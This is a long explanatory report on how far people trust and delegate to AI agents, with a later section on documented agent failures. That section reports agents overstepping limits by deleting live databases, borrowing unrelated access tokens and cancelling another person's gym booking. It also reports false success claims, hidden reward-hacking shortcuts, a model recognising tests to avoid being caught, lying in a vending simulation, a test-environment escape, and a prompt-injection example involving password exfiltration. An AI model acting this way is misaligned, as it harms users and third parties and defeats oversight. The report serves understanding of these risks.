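Users appear more cautious in surveys than in usage records. In April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, but 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot. Sixty percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Many still worried about accuracy, although the share who strongly agreed that it was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%.

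Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey ran from late June to early August and received 30,903 valid responses. Almost half of those who answered would trust AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). The respondents volunteered, many through the site and its mailing list, so they may not be typical. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism had become "a critical safeguard" as agents grew more autonomous.

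Survey results depend heavily on the question, though. Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents reliably, surveyed more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders, mostly in the United States, and found that 85.5% trusted agents' output "at least somewhat". That is compatible with Stack Overflow's 6.6%, because people can somewhat trust an agent without trusting it with sensitive work. In the same survey, 41.1% ran into problems with agents at least daily, so trusting them somewhat evidently didn't mean expecting them to work smoothly.

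In Stack Overflow's survey, 63% of developers said they rarely or never use autopilot, while Anthropic's records show that a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Both figures can be true. Anthropic counts sessions rather than people, so someone who starts ten sessions a day counts ten times in its records and once in the survey. Stack Overflow also surveyed people who use other agents or none. And someone who uses bypass mode but reads all the code afterwards may not call that autopilot.

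The software company JetBrains found signs of that kind of checking in a survey of 28,945 developers. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that more than half of the working developers who used coding agents had done over 60% of their development tasks with them in the past month. But 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% thought the AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years.

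### What people hand to a browser agent

Programmers can test an agent's work and easily undo most of its mistakes, but people who let an agent use the web for them often can't do either. The best early evidence about these users comes from Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can click, type and fill in forms. A study by Yang and colleagues, published in December 2025, examined hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet from July to October 2025. It counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, which excluded ordinary searches.

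The tasks The Indian Express describes were mundane. People had the agent research and edit documents, look for products and manage their account settings. About 55% of the agentic requests were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. But some of these tasks require more trust than they seem to. An agent that changes account settings is logged in as the user, so the website treats whatever it does as the user's own decision.

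Comet was new at the time and its users were early adopters, so the wider public may well be more reluctant. The records also contain only what people asked for, so they leave out anyone who considered letting the agent book a flight and decided against it.

Comet's users had much less say over the agent's freedom than Claude Code's users did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, rated browser agents near the top of its autonomy scale and found that Comet gave users no way to intervene while a task was running. Only 5 of the 30 agents had a mode for watching critical actions as they happened. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, co-wrote a guide to adopting agents that cites research finding that people are most willing to use an agent with moderate freedom to make decisions. They felt that an agent with less freedom was hardly worth having, and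 that they lost control when it had more.

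## Do users expect too little of agents, or too much?

Many users seem to expect both too little and too much. They hold back large jobs that agents could finish, and they accept work they can't judge. The evidence for too much trust is stronger because it includes experiments that compared what people believed with what happened. The evidence that people ask for too little is mostly usage records and striking examples, and the best-known version of the argument comes from Anthropic, which earns more when users delegate larger jobs.

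### Anthropic's deployment overhang

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Its first piece of evidence was that the longest Claude Code turns had grown steadily longer, which it took as a sign that models had some of the ability before anyone used it.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compared its usage records with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. In those records, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

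The steady growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because people don't all change their habits on the day a model comes out, and a sudden improvement could easily produce a gradual rise in use. The staff figures depend on Claude's own judgement of which tasks were hard and which succeeded. Even if Claude judged perfectly, the figures show that people gave agents more freedom as the results improved, which is what well-informed users would do. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need evidence that the agents could have done as well with even fewer interventions.

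The comparison with METR sets how long a task would take a person (five hours) against how long the agent ran (42 minutes). An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the difference in what is measured could explain the whole gap. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and says it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but still concludes that together they suggest users are lagging behind.

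METR's five-hour figure also applies only if the user accepts failure half the time. If Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was a quarter as long, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a user who wanted that reliability should have delegated at most 75 minutes of human work. At seven times human speed, the agent would finish that in about 11 minutes. By this rough calculation, the most ambitious users were already delegating tasks much longer than the agent could reliably complete. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, equivalent to about five minutes of human work, which is far below the 75-minute limit. But that turn may have been one exchange in a long job, or the user may have had only a small job to do.

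### Abilities that nobody advertises

In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) makes the broader claim that models can do more than almost anyone uses them for. Mollick, who writes a newsletter about using AI, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a copy of a forthcoming book and asked for a trailer told from an AI's point of view. The agent opened Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, and built an animated scene. It also wrote a script with jokes and found ways to generate voices, music and sound effects. The film was ready 45 minutes later. Mollick hadn't known beforehand that the model could operate Blender.

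Mollick also had Claude Fable 5.1 reconstruct the library of the Italian writer Umberto Eco in 3D. The agent couldn't find a floor plan, so it worked out the rooms from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed the roughly 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots and marked every book as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick thinks a project like this would have taken people weeks.

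If someone who follows AI as closely as Mollick can be surprised by what a model can do, most users probably don't know much of what it can do. An ordinary program lists its functions in menus, but an agent usually has a text box, and its abilities depend on the model and the other software it can reach. Users who ask for too much see the agent fail, but those who ask for too little get a good answer and never find out what else was possible. If Mollick had asked for a trailer script, the agent would probably have written one without using Blender.

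Mollick adds that AI rarely offers ideas from other fields unless the user knows to ask for them. Users can also struggle to see what to ask for when reviewing existing work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants were often unsure what to question in an agent's work or how to improve it.

People seem to take up agents when they see colleagues using them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 for *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. When more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used the command-line version of Copilot, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when nobody had. If the engineer's own manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Colleagues often do similar work, though, so the agent may just have suited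 some groups better.

Engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Some engineers who didn't adopt them may have missed a similar gain, although a merged pull request isn't necessarily valuable. But engineers who already used Copilot in their code editors were more likely to try the command-line version and less likely to keep using it. Those who stopped can't have done so because they didn't know about the tool.

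Mollick chose his examples for fun, and a mistake in them, such as a book on the wrong shelf, harms nobody. They show what an agent can produce when its user knows the subject and can ask for another version, but not how often an agent would succeed at work that somebody depends on.

### Good reasons to ask for less

Some users know what an agent can do and still give it small tasks, partly because of cost. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report about a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in a month, which could have cost the company more than $1.4 million.

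Users' expectations also depend on risk. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave five everyday tasks to a general-purpose agent. They often put up with imperfect work, but not with unauthorised actions that they couldn't undo or that other people would see. The study calls their reaction to such actions "delegation regret". The agent hadn't necessarily made a mistake, but it had gone beyond what they would have allowed.

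The agent may also lack information that the user has. A developer may sensibly do a ten-minute job by hand if explaining a customer's unusual tax arrangements to the agent would take half an hour. Someone also has to check the agent's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research showing that the extra code AI produces leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Anthropic itself points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort.

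When an agent finds its own way to do a task, its work can be harder to check. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people asked agents for slides and were surprised when the agents wrote code to make the slides. One participant felt left out of the process and doubted that the approach would work. Mollick enjoyed a similar surprise, but he could judge the finished film by watching it.

Usage records show that all these people give agents small tasks. To find out why, researchers would have to change one condition at a time.

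| Possible reason for small requests | Change that should lead to bigger ones |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what agents can do | A demonstration on similar work |
| Cost | Free tokens |
| Risk | A sealed environment, or an easy way to undo actions |
| Missing context | Written background that the agent can read |
| Labour of checking | A reliable test suite |

Researchers could make each change for a randomly chosen group of users and see whether they asked for more. They should also record over some months whether those users used what the agents produced, because an impressive demonstration might make people overconfident. Comparing OpenAI's staff with its customers can't settle the question, because the two groups differ in several of these conditions at once. Not knowing what agents can do surely explains some of the gap, but neither Anthropic's records nor Mollick's examples show how much.

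### Expecting to save a minute and saving seconds

To delegate sensibly, people need to know roughly how much time they will save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short article, and the AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o.

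The second experiment, with 1,601 people, provided the main comparison. One group predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They predicted the times without AI quite accurately, but expected tasks to take 43 seconds with AI when they actually took 86. On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt and then read the answer.

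AI reduced the mental effort people reported, though by less than they expected. Choosing it for a simple sum may therefore be rational, but people who do it to save time are usually wrong. Practice with AI made this misjudgment worse. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

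In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a closely related experiment, people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no clear difference on the easy ones. These results don't show that people overestimate what agents save on long jobs, because writing a prompt takes up much of a one-minute task but very little of a one-day task.

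Experienced programmers have made a similar mistake on real work. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers do tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no speed-up.

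METR thinks the true improvement was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. But nobody timed the tasks developers kept out, so those figures are the developer's own expectation, and developers' expectations had been wrong in the first trial.

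The 2025 slowdown no longer applies because agents have become far more capable, but the lesson about self-assessment may last longer. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in their work's value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for things that would once have taken too long to be worth doing, such as an attractive dashboard that a project doesn't need. Seven people put the increase in value at tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, likewise found that benefits appeared more consistently in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

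### A finished analysis with a hidden mistake

People can also misjudge the quality of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same task with the same coding agent while thinking aloud. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. The task, a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

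The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a reasonable substitute. Without guidance, the agent invented a circular one, an error data scientists call label leakage. For example, suppose it labels anyone who sends few emails and attends few meetings as having "left", then trains a model to predict that label from emails and meetings. The model will be right more than 90% of the time, but only because it has learned the agent's own definition.

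Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this mistake in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed. Four of them were among the more expert participants. Asking the agents to check their work didn't help either. One participant had agents criticise each other, and the agents still missed the leakage.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of it. One designer sent only two prompts, first pasting in the entire brief and asking for a plan, then asking whether the result met the requirements. The analysis contained everything the brief required, but the designer couldn't explain any of it afterwards. Another designer spent the session asking questions and produced almost nothing. On average, participants who understood their work well completed 30% of what the brief required, while the others completed 76%.

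Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. People with a good understanding scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The researchers also chose a task that the agent would get wrong by default, and allowed 30 minutes for work that job applicants had several days to do. With more time, some of those who delegated might have found the mistake.

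People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their finished work, but the graders didn't rate that work any higher. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in supervising the agent than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. So when managers ask staff whether they check AI's work, the staff may sincerely give the wrong answer.

### Calibrated trust

Researchers have studied these problems in autopilots and factory controls for decades. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it for work it can't do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted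 off course for 24 hours before running aground. People who distrust a system reject it even though it would have helped, as some paper mill workers did with automatic controls.

A user's trust in an agent can match its average success rate and still be wrong for every task. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of library upgrades and 45% of sales forecasts, and the web shop's developer expects it to succeed at 70% of everything. That is its average if the developer assigns equal numbers of upgrades and forecasts. But the developer will waste time watching upgrades that rarely fail and accept forecasts that usually do. Lee and See would say this trust lacks functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the things the system does. Telling the developer to trust the agent more would make the forecasting problem worse, and telling them to trust it less would waste even more time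 on upgrades.

Users also have to adjust their trust as agents and their tasks change. Trust that was accurate for an agent in 2025 would be far too low for the same task by the end of 2026. Even updated trust can be too high if the developer then moves the agent to a program with no tests.

Lee and See distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it. Someone can trust a machine and still not use it because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. This distinction is another problem for the deployment overhang argument, because short turns show how much people rely on agents but not how much they trust them. Ma and colleagues similarly found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated.

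### What expertise changes

Mollick, citing research by Anthropic, writes that experts get more and better work out of AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the specific task. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner.

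| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so people don't need to master a subject to direct an agent well. Having a software job mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people with software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for other users.

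Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which weakens the comparison. One sign of expertise was the user correcting Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, which may partly depend on how well the session went. Anthropic compared sessions with work of similar kind and value, but couldn't see whether anyone used the results. "Verified" success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. An analysis with label leakage could have qualified, since it ran without errors and its author was happy with it.

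Anthropic's experts got more work out of each prompt, while the experts in Ma's study more often broke the task into steps and finished less of it. Both approaches can be good judgement. One data scientist told Ma and colleagues that in daily work they now read only summaries of the agent's work, but started by hand when the data was unfamiliar. Lee and See recommend this kind of specificity, but expertise didn't guarantee it. Another experienced data scientist handed everything to subagents, as usual, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

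### Learning how far to trust an agent

Practice alone doesn't reliably teach people to judge an agent. It made Yu's participants worse at judging time, and after doing the task, only 4 of Ma's 20 participants changed their view of how closely they supervised AI. Two designers who read much of the agent's output closely still scored only 38% for validity, because they didn't know what a mistake would look like.

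People who are generally wary of automation may not be better at supervising it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%. This was one laboratory result with older technology.

Knowing the subject helps more. In Anthropic's interviews about judging AI's work, people named lack of expertise as a barrier more often than any other, including lack of time. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's advice. Some changed how they worked after missing one of Claude's errors. Ma and colleagues found that everyone who ended with a good understanding had either asked questions throughout or challenged the agent's choices, often while working in small steps. They also cite experiments in which people relied on AI more sensibly once they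 had a more accurate view of their own ability.

Appearance is a poor guide to quality, but Anthropic found that users were less likely to check AI's work when it looked polished, according to The Decoder. Only 30% of conversations included instructions about how to work together, such as asking Claude to object to mistaken assumptions. Anthropic recommends giving such instructions and questioning polished work in particular. The advice is sensible, but the report doesn't show that following it improves calibration.

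Measured results may help too. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey, and METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI in 2025. Users could collect similar evidence about themselves. Before giving an agent a job, they could write down how long they expect it to take, including checking, then compare that with the actual time and note what they had to redo. They would need a separate record for each kind of task, because a month of successful upgrades is little evidence of how well an agent will do the next sales forecast.

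## What goes wrong when nobody is watching?

In the best-documented accidents, an agent working on its assigned task did something nobody had authorised, or misjudged what an action would affect. Agents deleted two companies' live databases this way, in July 2025 and April 2026. Other failures do no visible damage, and the user may not find out for weeks. For example, an agent may take a shortcut that passes the tests, or report that unfinished work is done. Nobody knows how often these failures happen, because the public record contains only those that somebody noticed and reported.

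### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and most of its examples illustrate one of them, overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the company's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent got a login error and, without asking, searched settings files for other access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Agents also uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database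 that a service depended on. When a check stopped one agent from releasing software, it ran the command again with the check turned off.

Anthropic finds such actions hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile. Working around obstacles is also much of what makes an agent useful.

In August 2026, an Australian called Andrew was using OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the top of the list. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes its message to Andrew: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already". Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked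 with booking a gym class hacks system*.

Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of an agent achieving a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew had only asked a question, but the agent took action. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* suggests that he probably couldn't have been much more careful, since hardly anyone asking for a gym class would think to tell the agent not to hack anything.

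An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. Zeal and error can be hard to tell apart, and Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to a misinterpreted instruction. But they need different remedies, because telling an agent to stay within its authority won't help if it has mistaken a colleague's job for the user's.

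Sometimes the harm starts when a third party plants instructions in material the agent will read, an attack researchers call prompt injection. It can work because the harness puts everything the agent reads into the same prompt as the user's request. Anthropic illustrates this with a file that tells the agent to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation". The example isn't from the incident log, and much of the published evidence on these attacks comes from tests and demonstrations. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's new model of that name resisted them "in most test scenarios". An agent that reads hundreds of web pages overnight gives an attacker many chances to find an attack that works.

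Finally, a model might pursue aims of its own. Anthropic wrote that it didn't currently see this in practice, though it checks for it in every model it releases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The agent was trying to score well on the cybersecurity benchmark its testers had set, though many people thought it was pursuing its own aims. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security professor Alan Woodward says "It's not gone rogue" and calls what it did cheating. Engadget mentions another ambiguous case, in which an OpenClaw agent wrote a hostile article about a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent may have simply been trying to get the code accepted, not acting out of resentment.

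Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that behaves well when it thinks it's being watched might behave differently when it doesn't. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. But thezvi points out that it is also much better at recognising tests, and quotes one passage of reasoning in which the model decided not to hijack a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

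### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had been building an app for nine days with an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people write and run software in a web browser. The app and its database of executive contacts were both on Replit's platform, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, but the agent ran commands that deleted the live database. In messages that Lemkin published and Tom's Hardware reproduced, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and acted without permission. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, according to the software blogger Vanlightly.

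Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Evidently an agent meant to develop the app could also delete its live data, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The false advice about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up data that Replit still had.

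The second company was PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, tells the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway's tokens weren't limited to one purpose. A single command took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

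When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the accident combined two of Anthropic's causes, since the agent was overeager in borrowing the token and mistaken about staging. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model composes such explanations afterwards. The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, but that rule prohibited destructive Git commands, and deleting a volume isn't one. Any list of forbidden commands will leave some out, though a sensible colleague would have seen that the rule's purpose applied here too.

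PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect their cars. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company later recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data again. Railway's website had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used had not. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to that interface.

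### Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention

A shortcut in a program can go unnoticed for months, unlike a missing database, which customers notice within hours. Models learn shortcuts in training, when a program grades their answers and they get rewarded for whatever scores well, including tricks that exploit a flaw in the grading. Researchers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes experiments in which the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the grading rewarded the hinted answer even when it was wrong. Models learned to give that answer and usually justified it on other grounds in their written reasoning.

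That is a problem for the many AI companies that look for cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may make this check less reliable. Google applied such a penalty by accident, as Dragan and Popa explain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that over the training run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

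Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, it was taking 126 by the end and not mentioning 46. The problem had grown by about a quarter, but anyone who counted only the words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to mention them less.

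This was one small run, and the model never became a product. The result also concerns training, so it doesn't show that an agent will become more secretive if a user types "don't take shortcuts". But it is a good reason not to treat clean-looking reasoning as proof of honest work. Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors for this reason.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. This suggests that shortcuts are more likely where a model can see a grader. Someone who leaves an agent alone with a test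 suite and orders to make every test pass has set up something quite similar. The experiment didn't test whether a model treats an ordinary test suite as a grader, but the stubs in the Bun port and the deleted tests in Java migrations are the kind of behaviour one would expect if it did.

A shortcut can also harm other people while the figures the user checks look excellent. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the startup Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Gemini 4 Argon came third. According to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), it forged confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods along the way. In its reasoning, it decided to ignore one customer's refund request because paying would lower its score.

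### Work that isn't finished and goals that get lost

If an agent ends its turn with the message "Done, all tests pass", the harness delivers it without checking whether it's true, unless someone has added a separate check. The same model that did the work also wrote the message.

Some of the reports agents give on their work are false, like the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. Others are true but misleading, as when a program compiles only because of stubs, or every test passes because the agent disabled the one that failed. To catch the misleading ones, the user has to ask what the agent changed to make the report true, since checking its accuracy won't reveal the problem.

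Newer models seem to be improving. thezvi reports from Google's documents that Gemini 4 Argon hallucinates (invents facts) less than a third as often as before, and that it less often continues with tasks it can't do. But thezvi also complains that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead, and that many of the scores were impossible to interpret. Users also can't work out from a relative improvement how often an agent will report a job as finished when it isn't.

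An agent can also lose track of what it is supposed to do over a long run. Early instructions can disappear when the harness summarises the history, and Heumann's agents drifted from their instructions during the decompilation project. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude model running a shop claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional home address.

An agent can ignore an instruction for reasons other than a long context. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a bug in the mode that was supposed to enforce such limits. Argon hadn't forgotten its instructions in the vending test either. It pursued the part of the job that the test measured and neglected the honesty any shop owner would have expected. These causes look alike from outside, so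 it is hard to measure how often agents really lose track of their goal.

### Why long runs make it worse

Each call to the model includes the history of the run, so an early mistake becomes part of the evidence for every later decision. Suppose the web shop's agent concludes that version 5 of the invoice library gives prices in pounds, when it gives them in pence. It adjusts the tax calculation to fit. When a test fails, it changes the test to match the new code, and then it updates the documentation. By morning the code, the test and the documentation all agree, and a reviewer has to look outside the agent's work to find the mistake. If a subagent falsely reports success, the main agent may build on that report too.

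The longer an agent's mistake goes unnoticed, the more work depends on it. If an agent makes one mistake at a random moment in an eight-hour run and the user checks only at the end, the agent will have worked for an average of four hours after the mistake. If the user checks every hour and reliably catches the mistake, the average falls to half an hour.

Late discovery can also turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. Crane noticed the deletion and was contacting Railway within ten minutes. If a similar accident happened at six on a Friday evening, Railway's new 48-hour limit would expire at six on Sunday, and a company that looked on Monday morning could be too late. Even specialists testing agents can be slow to notice a problem. OpenAI's test agents exploited the company's own systems for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark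 side of machine autonomy* (2026).

### How often does this happen?

Public incident lists can't be used to calculate how often agents fail, because that requires the total number of failures and the number of runs. The lists can't include failures that nobody noticed, and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they fixed quietly. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many runs there were. A list of 50 accidents would mean a rate of one in 20,000 if there were a million runs, but one in 20 million if there were a billion. If only one accident in a hundred became public, either rate would be a hundred times too low.

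The entries depend on early news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, files the Replit case under The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The OECD's AI-written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Someone who read only Crane's first account of the PocketOS case would also wrongly conclude that the data was permanently lost.

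Dramatic stories also spread for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Engadget suspects that some of them suit AI companies, because an agent that goes too far still sounds powerful. The gym story is based on an account by Andrew, who works in the AI industry and whose surname isn't public. ASD's statement cites the ABC's report and doesn't mention any investigation by ASD.

Company records are better but still don't provide a rate of overeager actions. Anthropic collected 52 real examples to test its automatic approver. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the collection is missing any that staff overlooked. Anthropic also tested the approver on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, but that was a separate sample, so dividing 52 by 10,000 wouldn't give a rate. To get one, a company would have to choose unattended runs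 at random and examine each closely, including those whose users were happy with the result.

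## Does approving each action keep a person in control?

A permission prompt, unlike a later review, lets the user stop an action before it happens. But in the largest experiment so far, people shown one dangerous command among ordinary ones approved it about six times in seven. An automatic approver blocked most of the same commands. Its error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has set out what the agent may do. In an independent test built around unclear requests, it missed four in five of the actions it should have stopped.

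### Why people stop reading prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many prompts in a row. Suppose the web shop's agent asks for permission 60 times in an afternoon, and the first 59 requests are to run tests, list folders and download packages. By the 60th, the developer has learned, correctly, that the answer is nearly always yes. Reading each request takes several seconds and has not yet given the developer a reason to refuse one.

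Psychologists found the same problem, which they call automation complacency, in pilots and plant operators long before AI agents existed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as checking an automated system less often than one should while monitoring it, and missing a failure as a result. It affects experts as well as novices. It is also more likely with highly reliable systems, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at supervising it.

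The longer people watch for rare, unpredictable signals, the worse they get at spotting them, according to research reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Passive supervisors also lose track of what the system is doing. When it fails, they may struggle to find the cause and choose a remedy, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

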